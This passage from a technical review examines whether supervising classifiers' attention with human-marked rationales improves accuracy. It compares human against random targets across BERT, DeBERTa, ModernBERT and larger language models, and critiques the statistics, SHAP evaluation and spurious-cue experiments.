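Ferreira and colleagues found that greater reliance on the highlighted words is an unlikely cause of the out-of-domain gains from supervision. The added loss itself may be the cause. It alters every training step whatever words it targets, and its weight gives researchers an extra setting to tune. Either could raise accuracy even if the choice of words contributed nothing, so comparing a supervised classifier with an ordinary one cannot show that the human highlights were useful. A better comparison keeps the loss but replaces the highlighted words with arbitrary ones, because any gain that remains cannot be due to the choice of words.

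Stacey and colleagues included a control of this kind in their e-SNLI experiments with BERT. They shuffled each attention target among the words of the same sentence, so the target kept its values but assigned them to arbitrary words. Accuracy in per cent:

| Attention target | SNLI | SNLI, harder subset | MNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 79.4 | 72.4 |
| Shuffled | 89.5 | 78.8 | 71.4 |
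| Human | 90.2 | 80.2 | 73.3 |

The choice of words clearly mattered here, since supervising attention with arbitrary words made the classifier slightly worse. Supervising all the final layer's heads also raised the share of attention on the first sentence of each pair, from less than a quarter in unsupervised BERT to about half. That shift alone cannot explain the gain, because the control's shuffled targets gave each sentence the same share of attention as the real ones.

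Other evidence points the opposite way. In the master's thesis *BERT, but Better*, Pieke (2023) defined a harsher control that flips the annotators' marks, so the loss pushes attention towards every word they left unmarked. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the thesis as an example of performance improving even when the loss steered attention away from informative words.

### Human, random and spread-out targets

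Herrewijnen and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. They trained BERT and DeBERTa on IMDb and SST for sentiment, HateXplain for hate speech, and VAST, a set of newspaper readers' comments labelled as for or against a topic. They used 100, 200 and 500 training examples from each dataset as well as the full training set, and also tested the classifiers on texts from eight other sources.

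The experiment had four conditions: no supervision, human rationales, random tokens, and a loss meant to spread attention over the whole text. The random target contained as many tokens as people had marked and excluded the marked ones where possible. In an average SST snippet, people marked 10 of 22 tokens, so the random target contains 10 of the other 12 and is close to the inverse of the human one.

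The table shows F1 on held-out texts from the two sentiment datasets. The supervised figures are averages over four losses: attention mass, KL divergence, absolute error and squared error. They leave out order loss because DeBERTa often failed to learn with it.

| Dataset and training examples | BERT, none | BERT, human | BERT, random | DeBERTa, none | DeBERTa, human | DeBERTa, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
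| IMDb, 100 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| IMDb, 200 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| IMDb, 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| IMDb, 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| SST, 100 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| SST, 200 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| SST, 500 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| SST, 6,541 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

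Random tokens did about as well as human-chosen ones in most rows. The main exception is BERT with 100 IMDb reviews, where human-chosen words were 11 points ahead. Much of that lead came from squared error, which gave 0.71 with human-chosen words and 0.41 with random ones.

Herrewijnen and colleagues report that supervision helped most with 100 or 200 examples, but some of these gains came from comparison with unsupervised models that had barely learned the task. A classifier that gives every text the same label has an F1 of about 0.33 on balanced data, and unsupervised BERT scored only 0.37 with 200 SST snippets. Learning rates also differed between conditions. With 100 snippets, the selected rate was 0.0000001 for unsupervised BERT and at least 200 times higher for the supervised versions. The published settings list one learning rate per loss, so models trained with human and random targets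 apparently shared the same rate. This makes comparing them with each other fairer than comparing either with the unsupervised model.

On the full training sets, where every model learned the task, the differences were small. Supervising attention with human-chosen words raised BERT's F1 by about one point on IMDb and 2.5 on SST, while using random words lowered it by about one on IMDb and raised it by about one on SST. The IMDb test set has only 189 reviews, so one point there corresponds to about two reviews.

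The results on texts from other sources were similar. Adding the attention-mass loss when training BERT on 500 IMDb reviews raised its F1 on Yelp from 0.53 to 0.78 with human words and 0.77 with random ones. The added loss could also lower F1 with either set of words. When DeBERTa was trained on all the IMDb reviews, the loss reduced its F1 on one set of difficult sentences from 0.70 to an average of 0.51 with human words and 0.47 with random ones.

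Hate speech is the clearest exception. With 500 HateXplain posts, DeBERTa's average F1 was 0.39 without supervision, 0.53 with random words and 0.70 with human words. But with all 14,102 posts, human and random words scored about the same, at 0.73 and 0.72. It is unclear whether human words gave BERT a similar advantage on familiar posts, because its published HateXplain table repeats the SST table digit for digit. The stance results are also hard to interpret because the VAST test set contains only 21 comments.

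### How different were the targets?

Random words might match human ones because the choice of words is unimportant, or because the two targets were nearly the same. Herrewijnen and colleagues built the human target with a plain softmax. If they treated random tokens in the same way, the share of the target that would have to move to turn one into the other is

$$\frac{k(e-1)}{ke + (n-k)}$$

where k of the n tokens have marks and the random set avoids all of them. This share is 10 per cent for an average IMDb review and 44 per cent for an average SST snippet.

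The human and random targets for an IMDb review are therefore 90 per cent identical, and both are nearly flat. Human supervision also changed BERT's attention very little on the full IMDb set, where the AUC of the attention weights against the human marks was 0.64 without supervision and between 0.63 and 0.70 with it. On SST, the AUC rose from 0.49 to between 0.74 and 0.83, so the similar F1 scores there are better evidence that the choice of words mattered little.

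Random supervision on SST also brought attention somewhat closer to the human marks, though it was designed to avoid them. With 200 snippets, BERT's attention had an AUC of 0.36 without supervision and between 0.53 and 0.59 with random words. A random draw can't be predicted from the text, so the classifier's best general response is to spread its attention out. This may stop it from concentrating on tokens that reveal little about sentiment, such as punctuation, which received 14 per cent of unsupervised BERT's attention in Stacey and colleagues' experiments.

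The loss for spreading attention performed about the same as no supervision, but this result does not show whether flatter attention helps, because the loss probably had almost no effect on training. Its printed formula divides the entropy of the attention weights by the number of tokens, so it cannot exceed 0.013 for an average IMDb review. With the multiplier and weight used for 100 reviews, the term adds at most about 0.014 to a classification loss that starts near 0.69. For BERT on SST, the multiplier rounds to zero.

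### Does the added loss prevent overfitting?

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an attention loss acts as noise that keeps the classifier from overfitting, or memorising its training texts instead of learning patterns that hold for new ones. They cite Christopher Bishop, who showed in 1995 that adding a little random noise to a network's inputs has the same effect as a penalty favouring smoother functions.

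They tested the idea by shuffling the labels, so that a review's text gave no information about whether it was labelled positive or negative. A classifier can then reduce its training loss only by memorising each text's label, which raises its loss on other texts. Without attention supervision, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With an attention loss (squared error for BERT, absolute error for DeBERTa), neither model converged. The loss curves were similar whether the words were chosen by people or at random.

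This shows that the added loss hinders memorisation, but not that less memorisation caused the higher F1 scores, because a loss that slows the learning of shuffled labels might also slow the learning of real ones. The training runs may also have been too short for overfitting. They took five passes through the data in batches of 16, or about 35 steps with 100 examples and 65 with 200. Both models took more steps than that to begin overfitting in the shuffled-label test, although a smaller set may take fewer steps to memorise. Many of the unsupervised models in those runs also scored close to a constant guess, which looks more like a failure to learn than overfitting.

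Random words are also more like noise than the words people mark, because a classifier can partly predict from a text which words people will mark, and on SST it evidently learned to do so. Human-marked words might therefore slow memorisation differently from random words, even if the loss curves look similar.

A more complete test would remove the words and use another way to discourage overfitting. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) did this for models that answer questions about images. In its main dataset, the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and testing, so a model that learns to guess the usual answer does badly. The paper examined two methods that push a model's gradients towards image regions people consider relevant. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one of them, HINT, and for a loss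 that ignores the image and always trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero.

| Added loss | Training set | Test set, usual answers changed | Another dataset, usual answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| Zero score for every answer | 75.7 | 48.2 | 62.4 |

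All four losses produced the same gain of about eight points. They also lowered accuracy on the training set and on the dataset where the usual answers stayed the same. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the losses worked by making the model forget the usual answers. This is stronger evidence than the shuffled-label experiment because a loss with no information about relevant regions reproduced the whole benefit. Herrewijnen and colleagues ran no equivalent test, such as a comparison with stronger dropout, which switches off random units during training.

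However, supervision with the true regions sometimes helps more than supervision with random ones. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replied to Shrestha and colleagues with a method that trains a model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone and to be unsure when it sees only irrelevant ones. It also pushes the model's gradients towards the relevant regions. On a set of computer-generated scenes, accuracy was 71.4 per cent without supervision, 72.8 with the true regions and 69.7 with random ones. When the usual answers changed, the figures were 36.8, 43.8 and 33.3.

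Random regions probably did harm here because the method trains the model to answer from whatever regions the annotation marks. The model cannot meet this training objective by changing only its explanation, as it often can with an attention loss. Ying and colleagues also tried supervising attention weights directly, but dropped this after early experiments suggested it was ineffective.

### Reviews with planted punctuation

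Words chosen by people had a clearer advantage when Herrewijnen and colleagues gave BERT a shortcut. They altered the punctuation in a quarter, half or three quarters of 500 IMDb reviews. In the altered reviews, they changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark if the review was positive, and every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark if it was negative. A classifier could then label these reviews from punctuation alone.

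The classifiers were tested on reviews with the same cues, on unmodified reviews, and on reviews with reversed cues, where positive reviews had question marks and negative ones had exclamation marks. The table shows F1 for squared error with BERT and absolute error with DeBERTa.

| Model and share of training reviews with cues | Reversed: none | Reversed: random | Reversed: human | Unmodified: none | Unmodified: random | Unmodified: human |
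|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| BERT, 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| BERT, 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| DeBERTa, 50% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeBERTa, 75% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Attention targets chosen by humans did better than random ones on reversed cues in every row. Avoiding punctuation cannot explain the difference, because Herrewijnen and colleagues also kept exclamation marks and question marks out of the random targets. Both kinds of supervision drew attention away from the cue, but only the human targets drew it towards words that express an opinion.

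Marking opinion words probably matters more when reviews contain a planted punctuation cue than in ordinary training, because once the classifier can predict the labels from punctuation, the classification loss is close to zero and gives it little reason to learn anything else. The attention loss still encourages it to distinguish opinion words from the rest. In reviews without a planted cue, the labels already encourage this, so the marks add less.

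Supervision reduced BERT's dependence on the cue without removing it. An F1 of 0.27 on reversed cues is still much worse than guessing. With cues in three quarters of the training reviews, human words raised F1 on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, yet BERT got almost every review with reversed cues wrong. It seems to have learned about opinion words as well as the cue, not instead of it. Suppose the punctuation in a positive review adds 5 to the score for "positive", and supervision raises the contribution of the opinion words from 0 to 2:

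| Classifier | Usual cue | Reversed cue | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Supervised with human words | +7 | −3 | +2 |

In BERT's results, the supervised classifier is now right when there is no cue, but a reversed cue still affects its prediction more than the words do.

A larger supervision weight might strengthen the effect. When half the training reviews had cues, raising the weight on human-chosen words improved F1 on reviews with reversed cues, and raising it on random words helped less. Researchers normally choose the weight that scores best on texts like the training data, where a shortcut still works, so ordinary tuning could easily settle on a weight too small to counter the shortcut.

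The DeBERTa results are much less certain than BERT's. With cues in a quarter of the reviews, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.24 for human words and 0.34 for random ones, so the 0.21 gap between them could easily be chance. The advantage of human words also depends on the loss. When BERT was trained with order loss and cues in three quarters of the reviews, F1 on unmodified reviews was 0.76 with human words and 0.77 with random ones, both well above the 0.55 without supervision. Herrewijnen and colleagues also did not test a subtler cue, such as an actor's name that appears mostly in positive reviews.

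### Why SHAP did not register the change

Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP to look for changes in what the classifiers relied on. They computed a SHAP value for every token in up to 100 test texts and used AUC to compare the resulting ranking with the human marks.

On the full SST set, BERT's SHAP explanations had an AUC of 0.64 without supervision, between 0.60 and 0.62 with human words, and about the same with random ones. In general, the explanations matched the marks better when classifiers were more accurate, but they did not follow changes in attention. HateXplain was an exception. When DeBERTa trained on all the posts, its average SHAP AUC over the same four losses rose from 0.57 to 0.72 with human words and to 0.70 with random words, so the choice of words can explain little of the increase.

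The results for planted cues are more puzzling. With cues in three quarters of the reviews, human supervision raised BERT's F1 on unmodified reviews by 28 points, but the SHAP AUC rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that supervision changes a classifier's decisions only subtly, or that SHAP cannot detect the change. A gain of 28 points is not subtle, so SHAP, or the way they scored it, must have missed something.

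One likely reason is that AUC gives every marked token equal weight. An average IMDb review has 33 marked tokens, but a classifier may need only a few of them. If supervision moved four marked tokens from the middle of the SHAP ranking to the top, each would outrank all the unmarked tokens instead of half of them, and the AUC would rise by $4 \times 0.5 / 33$, or 0.06. The standard deviation across runs was about 0.02, so even a change in the tokens that decide the classification could be hard to see.

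The signs of the SHAP values can also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues ranked tokens by how much they supported the predicted label. If a classifier labels "I hate this movie!" positive because of the exclamation mark, "hate" counts against the prediction and falls to the bottom of the ranking, even if the classifier gives it considerable weight. This would also help explain why more accurate classifiers had explanations closer to the human marks.

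SHAP also divides the credit for a repeated cue among all its occurrences. If the punctuation in the earlier example consists of 25 exclamation marks, each gets a value of 0.2. Four opinion words that together contribute 2 get 0.5 each, so they rank above every exclamation mark even though the punctuation still determines the label. Adding up the values for each group would be more informative than ranking individual tokens. The opinion words' share of the total would rise from zero to 29 per cent, and the punctuation would still account for the other 71 per cent.

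## Why do results differ between datasets and models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues found that human-marked words had a clear advantage over random ones only in some conditions. Results also vary between research groups, but their experiments differ in dataset, model, loss and tuning all at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) applied the same attention loss to 14 tasks and four models in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*.

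### One attention loss on 14 tasks

The 14 tasks come from six datasets. Three are SST, HateXplain (in two versions that differ only in the marks) and e-SNLI. In the fourth, AURC-8, the classifier decides whether a sentence makes an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. One version tests it on its training topics and the other on new ones. In the remaining eight tasks, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains a certain type of phrase, such as an adverb phrase, or a certain type of name, such as a person's. The marks in these eight tasks are the phrases or names themselves, so they are correct by construction.

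The models have between 110 and 160 million parameters. BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT let every token attend to the whole text, while Pythia and GPT-Neo read from left to right, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. Kamp and colleagues trained each model three times per task with the attention loss and three times without. The loss is a binary cross-entropy between the final layer's attention weights and the marks, added to the classification loss with a supervision weight of 1:

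$$L_{att} = -\sum_t \big[m_t \log a_t + (1-m_t)\log(1-a_t)\big]$$

This formula treats each attention weight as a separate yes-or-no prediction, although the weights have to sum to 1. With k marked tokens, the loss is lowest when each has a weight of 1/k, as with a normalised target. If no tokens are marked, the loss is lowest when attention is uniform.

The table shows the change in F1 in per cent. An asterisk means that the 95 per cent interval excludes zero. The last two rows give the range over four tasks and have no asterisks.

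| Task | Training texts | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments, familiar topics | 4,193 | +1* | −7* | +1 | −1 |
| Arguments, new topics | 4,000 | +14* | −7 | −3 | −3 |
| SST | 6,917 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| HateXplain, words any annotator marked | 15,379 | +1 | +7* | +22* | +2 |
| HateXplain, words all annotators marked | 15,379 | −1 | +3 | +14* | +2 |
| e-SNLI | 549,339 | 0 | 0 | −2* | −1* |
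| Types of phrase | 8,936 | 0 to +3 | −2 to +3 | −5 to +5 | −5 to +4 |
| Types of name | 14,041 | −1 to +1 | 0 to +3 | −2 to +2 | 0 to +3 |

Average F1 rose on about half of the tasks for each model, but far fewer of these gains held up when Kamp and colleagues computed intervals by resampling the three runs:

| Model | Tasks with a higher average | Gains whose interval excludes zero | Losses whose interval excludes zero |
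|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 (83%) | 1 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 (43%) | 2 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 (25%) | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Kamp and colleagues advise caution because three runs is a small sample. A confidence interval resampled from three runs per version is a little under 60 per cent as wide as the standard one based on the t distribution. If supervision had no effect, nearly a fifth of these resampled intervals would still exclude zero, giving about five gains and five losses across the 56 comparisons. The table has ten gains and six losses. Three of BERT's five seemingly reliable gains are only about 1 per cent, so they could easily be due to chance. BERT's gain on new topics and ModernBERT's larger gain on HateXplain are big enough that wider intervals would still exclude zero.

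With supervision, BERT's F1 on new topics rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to its F1 on familiar topics (0.81 without supervision and 0.82 with it). This is the best evidence in the experiment that human marks can help a classifier handle unfamiliar text. But the other three models did worse on new topics with supervision, on average, so the benefit may be specific to BERT.

Attention supervision raised ModernBERT's F1 by 22 per cent, from 0.50 to 0.61, but BERT scored 0.66 on the same posts without it. ModernBERT also scored below BERT on 13 of the 14 tasks before attention supervision, which is surprising for a newer model. Kamp and colleagues mostly used default settings, which probably suited ModernBERT badly. The attention loss may have partly made up for this.

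### Are the most informative marks the most useful?

Perhaps supervision helps when the marked words carry a lot of information about the label. Kamp and colleagues tested this with sufficiency, a common measure of how well a rationale supports a prediction without the rest of the text. If x is the full text, r contains only the marked words and y is the correct label, then

$$\text{suff}(x) = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid r)$$

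Suppose a classifier gives "I hate this movie" a 0.80 probability of being negative. If it gives "hate" alone a probability of 0.78, the score is 0.02, and the marked word is almost sufficient. If it gives "hate" alone only 0.45, the score is 0.35, so the other words contributed a good deal. The score can also be negative. In one SST snippet, the marked words "the greatest family-oriented" had a higher probability of being positive than the whole snippet, so the unmarked words had lowered that probability.

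The name is confusing because a high score means that the marks are not sufficient, so Kamp and colleagues call the measure "contextual impact". The score depends on the model as well as the marks. Average scores were positive for BERT overall but negative for ModernBERT.

If informative marks made better training targets, datasets with low sufficiency scores should have gained most from supervision. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency and gain across the six datasets was −0.49, in the expected direction but far from significant (p = 0.33). For the other models it was weak or absent. Six datasets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but sufficiency did not reliably predict where supervision would help.

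Kamp and colleagues raise redundancy as one possible reason. If a classifier can already predict the label from the marked words alone, it has evidently learned to use them, so training it to attend to them adds little. This would fit the results on sentiment, where words like "hate" are easy to learn from labels. BERT gained nothing on SST here, Joshi and colleagues found no improvement on SST itself, and McGuire and Tomuro (2021) found no gain in sentiment accuracy from attention supervision. But nobody has tested redundancy directly, for instance by supervising only the marked words that a classifier does not yet use.

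Kamp and colleagues also looked at individual texts and found the opposite of what they expected. On arguments about new topics, supervised BERT was right on 95 per cent of the tenth of texts with the highest scores, where context mattered most, but on only 33 per cent of the tenth with the lowest. They concluded that the score measures how marked and unmarked words interact, not how informative the marks are.

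But much of this pattern follows from the formula. The score contains P(y | x), the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. In a task with two classes, the score can be above 0.5 only if that probability is above 0.5, which means the prediction is right, and it can be below −0.5 only if the prediction is wrong. Kamp and colleagues observed these two thresholds in their plots. The thresholds are guaranteed only for the classifier that produced the scores, but the supervised version presumably makes many of the same predictions. The results for individual texts are therefore weak evidence about which marks are worth training on.

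With supervision, the average scores of BERT and Pythia, the two models tested, moved further from zero or varied more. If supervision had taught the models to rely on the marked words, those words should have come closer to being sufficient for the prediction, and the scores should have moved towards zero. The result agrees with the finding of Ferreira and colleagues that supervising the top layer did not make classifiers rely more on the marked words.

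### Training-set size, model type and the choice of marks

Researchers have varied each of these while holding the dataset fixed, so the evidence is experimental. Herrewijnen and colleagues showed that training-set size matters within a dataset, with gains on a few hundred examples, although random words often produced similar gains. Training-set size explains little of the difference between datasets. BERT gained nothing on either e-SNLI, which has 549,339 training pairs, or SST, which has 6,917 snippets. The two argument tasks have almost the same number of training sentences, yet BERT gained 1 per cent on one and 14 per cent on the other.

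More labelled text can also partly replace rationales. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) trained classifiers on pathology reports to identify where a cancer began, using human rationales as extra training examples rather than as a target for attention. Training on reports and rationales together brought attention closest to the words people had marked. Adding more reports instead of rationales worked about as well for attention to single tokens, but not to phrases.

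The choice of model clearly matters, since with the same posts and the same loss, ModernBERT gained 22 per cent and BERT gained 1 per cent. The reason is much less certain. Pythia, a left-to-right model, had three gains that held up and ModernBERT had only two, although Kamp and colleagues expected supervision to suit BERT and ModernBERT better than left-to-right models, which cannot attend to later words.

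The model's F1 score without supervision is a better predictor. Where that score was above 0.85, supervision changed it by between −2 and +3 per cent. Below that, the changes ranged from −7 to +22 per cent. A weak classifier has more room to change, but supervision can also make it worse. GPT-Neo had some of the lowest starting scores, but none of its gains held up.

Some papers also seem to disagree when their results are compatible. Stacey and colleagues improved BERT on SNLI by supervising attention, while Kamp and colleagues found no change on e-SNLI, which uses the same sentence pairs. But the improvement was only 0.4 points, a ratio of 1.004, which is within Kamp and colleagues' interval for BERT (0.995 to 1.012). Stacey and colleagues could detect such a small gain because they trained each version 25 times.

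The share of words that people mark does not predict which datasets show gains either. SST has the highest share, at 46 per cent of tokens, but three of the four models gained nothing on it. The share is about a fifth in both e-SNLI and HateXplain, but only HateXplain showed large gains. The comparison is not entirely fair, because many implementations average the loss over tokens, which makes supervision stronger when more tokens are marked. The phrase tasks, where only 1 per cent of tokens are marked, may therefore have received much weaker supervision.

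HateXplain allows a cleaner test because up to three people marked each post. Suppose one marks only "hate" in "I hate this movie", another marks "hate" and "movie", and a third marks "hate", "this" and "movie". The union of their marks contains three words and the intersection contains one. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* uses the words that at least half of the annotators marked, which here would be "hate" and "movie". *Disagreeing Rationales* compares all-or-nothing targets like this with soft targets that preserve the disagreement. Models in papers that report results on HateXplain may therefore have been trained on different targets. *HateXplain* reports an average overlap of 0.54 between annotators, compared with 0.36 for random marks, so the rule for combining their marks makes a real difference.

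Kamp and colleagues found that the union usually brought larger gains than the intersection, and concluded that disputed words are worth keeping. Their absolute scores do not support this, because the union's larger gains came from lower starting points and its final scores were no better. The unsupervised models are trained without the marks, so they should score about the same in both versions, yet ModernBERT scored 0.50 in the union version and 0.55 in the intersection version, and Pythia scored 0.58 and 0.62. With supervision, ModernBERT reached 0.61 and 0.62, and Pythia reached 0.62 and 0.64.

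The evidence that errors in the marks affect results is stronger, because Huang and colleagues deliberately degraded the marks. However, they did not apply their loss to attention.

### Text length, context and annotation instructions

The other explanations are largely conjecture. Text length affects how strongly some attention losses act, but no published experiment appears to have shortened a set of texts and measured how the benefit of supervision changes. Kamp and colleagues used only sentences, sentence pairs and short posts, so their results cannot show whether that benefit depends on text length.

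Supervision might also reach further into the network when the label depends on relations between words, as in SNLI, where the classifier has to compare two sentences. When Stacey and colleagues supervised three heads in the final layer on SNLI, the first sentence's share of attention rose from 31 to 55 per cent in the layer below, which they had not supervised. On sentiment classification, Ferreira and colleagues found the lower layers no more plausible after top-layer supervision.

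Stacey and colleagues suggest that supervision helped on the harder subset of SNLI because of the greater attention to the first sentence. This subset contains pairs that a model misclassifies if it sees only the second sentence. However, the two groups measured different things, and nobody has run both tests on both tasks.

Annotation instructions are a plausible cause of the differences because they determine which evidence people leave unmarked. Nguyen and colleagues blamed them for the lower F-scores on e-SNLI, and Zhong and colleagues suspected redundant marks in one of their two corpora. Testing either explanation would require two groups to mark the same texts under different instructions.

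The phrase and name tasks offer a partial check, because their marks contain exactly the words that determine the label. BERT gained at most 3 per cent on any of these tasks. Good marks are evidently not enough for a large gain, but BERT also had little room to improve, since it scored between 0.84 and 0.97 on these tasks without supervision.

### De-biased attention supervision in medicine and law

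In *De-biased Attention Supervision for Text Classification with Causality*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that attention supervision itself can affect classification performance, especially in specialised fields, because of two biases. One comes from the distribution of labels in the dataset, and the other from the number of labels a word occurs with, which varies from one to many.

Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary attention. The words "better" and "free" appear mostly in positive training sentences, so a classifier learns to give them a lot of attention and treat them as signs of a positive label, even where they are not.

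Wu and colleagues correct the label bias with backdoor adjustment, a standard technique from causal inference. If some factor z influences both x and y, a simple comparison of x and y mixes its influence with the effect of x. The adjustment estimates the relationship separately for each value of z, then averages the results according to how common each value is overall:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z)$$

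Here do(x) means setting x by intervention rather than observing it. For the word bias, they subtract the word's direct causal effect, presumably to stop a word from receiving attention just because it usually accompanies one label, regardless of the surrounding text.

The method reportedly produced higher accuracy and more coherent attention on two professional datasets, one medical and one legal. The approach makes sense for fields with many rare categories, but it involves a trade-off because word counts alone cannot show whether a word that occurs with only one diagnosis is a spurious cue, such as the name of a clinic, or the best evidence in the record, such as the name of a symptom.

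The benefit may also be limited to specialised texts. In Liu's later comparison, de-biased supervision beat unsupervised attention on only one of three general datasets. In *From Graph to Word Bag*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) used bags of words to supervise attention when telling apart easily confused criminal charges. They found that this worked especially well when some charges were much more common than others. This is consistent with the label-bias explanation, but it is not independent support because three researchers worked on both methods.

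### Causal Attention Tuning

Most of these experiments use classifiers with a few hundred million parameters at most. *CAT* (Causal Attention Tuning; Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended attention supervision to language models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, which generate their answers one token at a time. Another language model, ChatGLM-4-air, supplies the marks. From a few handwritten examples, a question and its answer, it lists which earlier words each important word depends on. For a problem about 20 bald eagles, 15 harpy eagles and 30 crowned eagles, the answer "65" would depend on the three numbers.

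These lists become a table with a row for each token the model has to generate. The loss averages the attention weights over all heads and layers. In row i, let $C_i$ be the average attention on the marked tokens and $N_i$ the average on the others. The loss is

$$L_{att} = \sum_i \max\left(0,\ \alpha - \frac{C_i}{N_i}\right)$$

so it is zero once the marked tokens receive at least α times as much attention as the rest. Its supervision weight shrinks by a factor of e with each pass through the data.

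The settings for α were mostly between 0.05 and 0.35, which looks strangely low because a value of 0.3 lets marked words receive less than a third as much attention as the others. This is probably because language models often put much of their attention on a meaningless token, such as the first one, which inflates $N_i$. Suppose the first of 100 tokens has 80 per cent of the attention and the other 99 share the rest equally. Five marked tokens among those 99 then have a ratio of 0.19, and reaching 0.3 means raising their attention by about half. The loss therefore sets a mild minimum for attention on marked words and, unlike a normalised target, leaves the rest of the distribution free.

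Han and colleagues built a test called the Spurious Token Game, in which the true causes are known. In its easier form, the model uses eight numbered attributes of a person to predict whether their risk of cancer is high or low. The risk depends only on smoking, weight and exercise. In training, three other attributes track these closely; for example, clothing size always equals weight. The out-of-distribution test breaks these links, so a model that relied on clothing size will make mistakes. In a harder form, the model uses 14 variables to predict a number from 0 to 100.

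The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the harder form and three training sizes of the easier one. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

| Model and training | Links intact: without | Links intact: with CAT | Links broken: without | Links broken: with CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, all parameters | 69.9 | 75.0 | 45.9 | 53.3 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, LoRA | 68.5 | 75.0 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
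| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all parameters | 75.4 | 81.7 | 59.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 80.5 | 80.4 | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 84.4 | 86.4 | 72.2 | 81.8 |

CAT's average gain was 4.0 points with the links intact and 7.6 with them broken, as we would expect if supervision reduced reliance on the spurious attributes. Some of the most striking results are less reliable. With broken links and 800 training examples, CAT raised Llama's accuracy from 64.5 to 90.5 per cent. But without supervision, Llama scored 86.3 per cent with 400 examples and 88.3 with 1,600, and CAT added only 2.8 and 1.0 points to those scores. The low score at 800 looks like an unlucky run, and Han and colleagues used a single random seed throughout.

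On arithmetic and science questions, the average gain was 1.6 points. Several of these differences come from a small number of questions. For example, Qwen's rise from 51 to 56 per cent on the arithmetic set SVAMP is ten problems out of 200. Han and colleagues also chose α separately for different models and tasks, a setting that the unsupervised models don't have.

One comparison, on another arithmetic dataset called MAWPS, avoids the tuning problem because they averaged accuracy over six values of α. When all parameters were trained, this average was 2.9 points higher than the unsupervised model's accuracy for TinyLlama and 3.4 points higher for Qwen. With LoRA, it was less than half a point higher for all three models. Much of the benefit on ordinary tasks may therefore depend on training the whole network.

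Han and colleagues compared CAT only with the same models trained without the attention loss, so they had no random-word control. Random words probably would not reproduce the gains on the Spurious Token Game, since human-chosen words also had an advantage over random ones when punctuation was planted as a shortcut. Random words might reproduce the gains on arithmetic, where the gains are small and no one planted a shortcut.

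Replacing ChatGLM-4-air with GPT-4o, a stronger and far more expensive annotator, made little difference on MAWPS. GPT-4o's marks gave a higher average in three of five comparisons and a lower one in two. Both annotators may have marked the right words, or the choice of words may matter little on this dataset. Training on an equal number of randomly chosen earlier words would distinguish these explanations at almost no extra cost.
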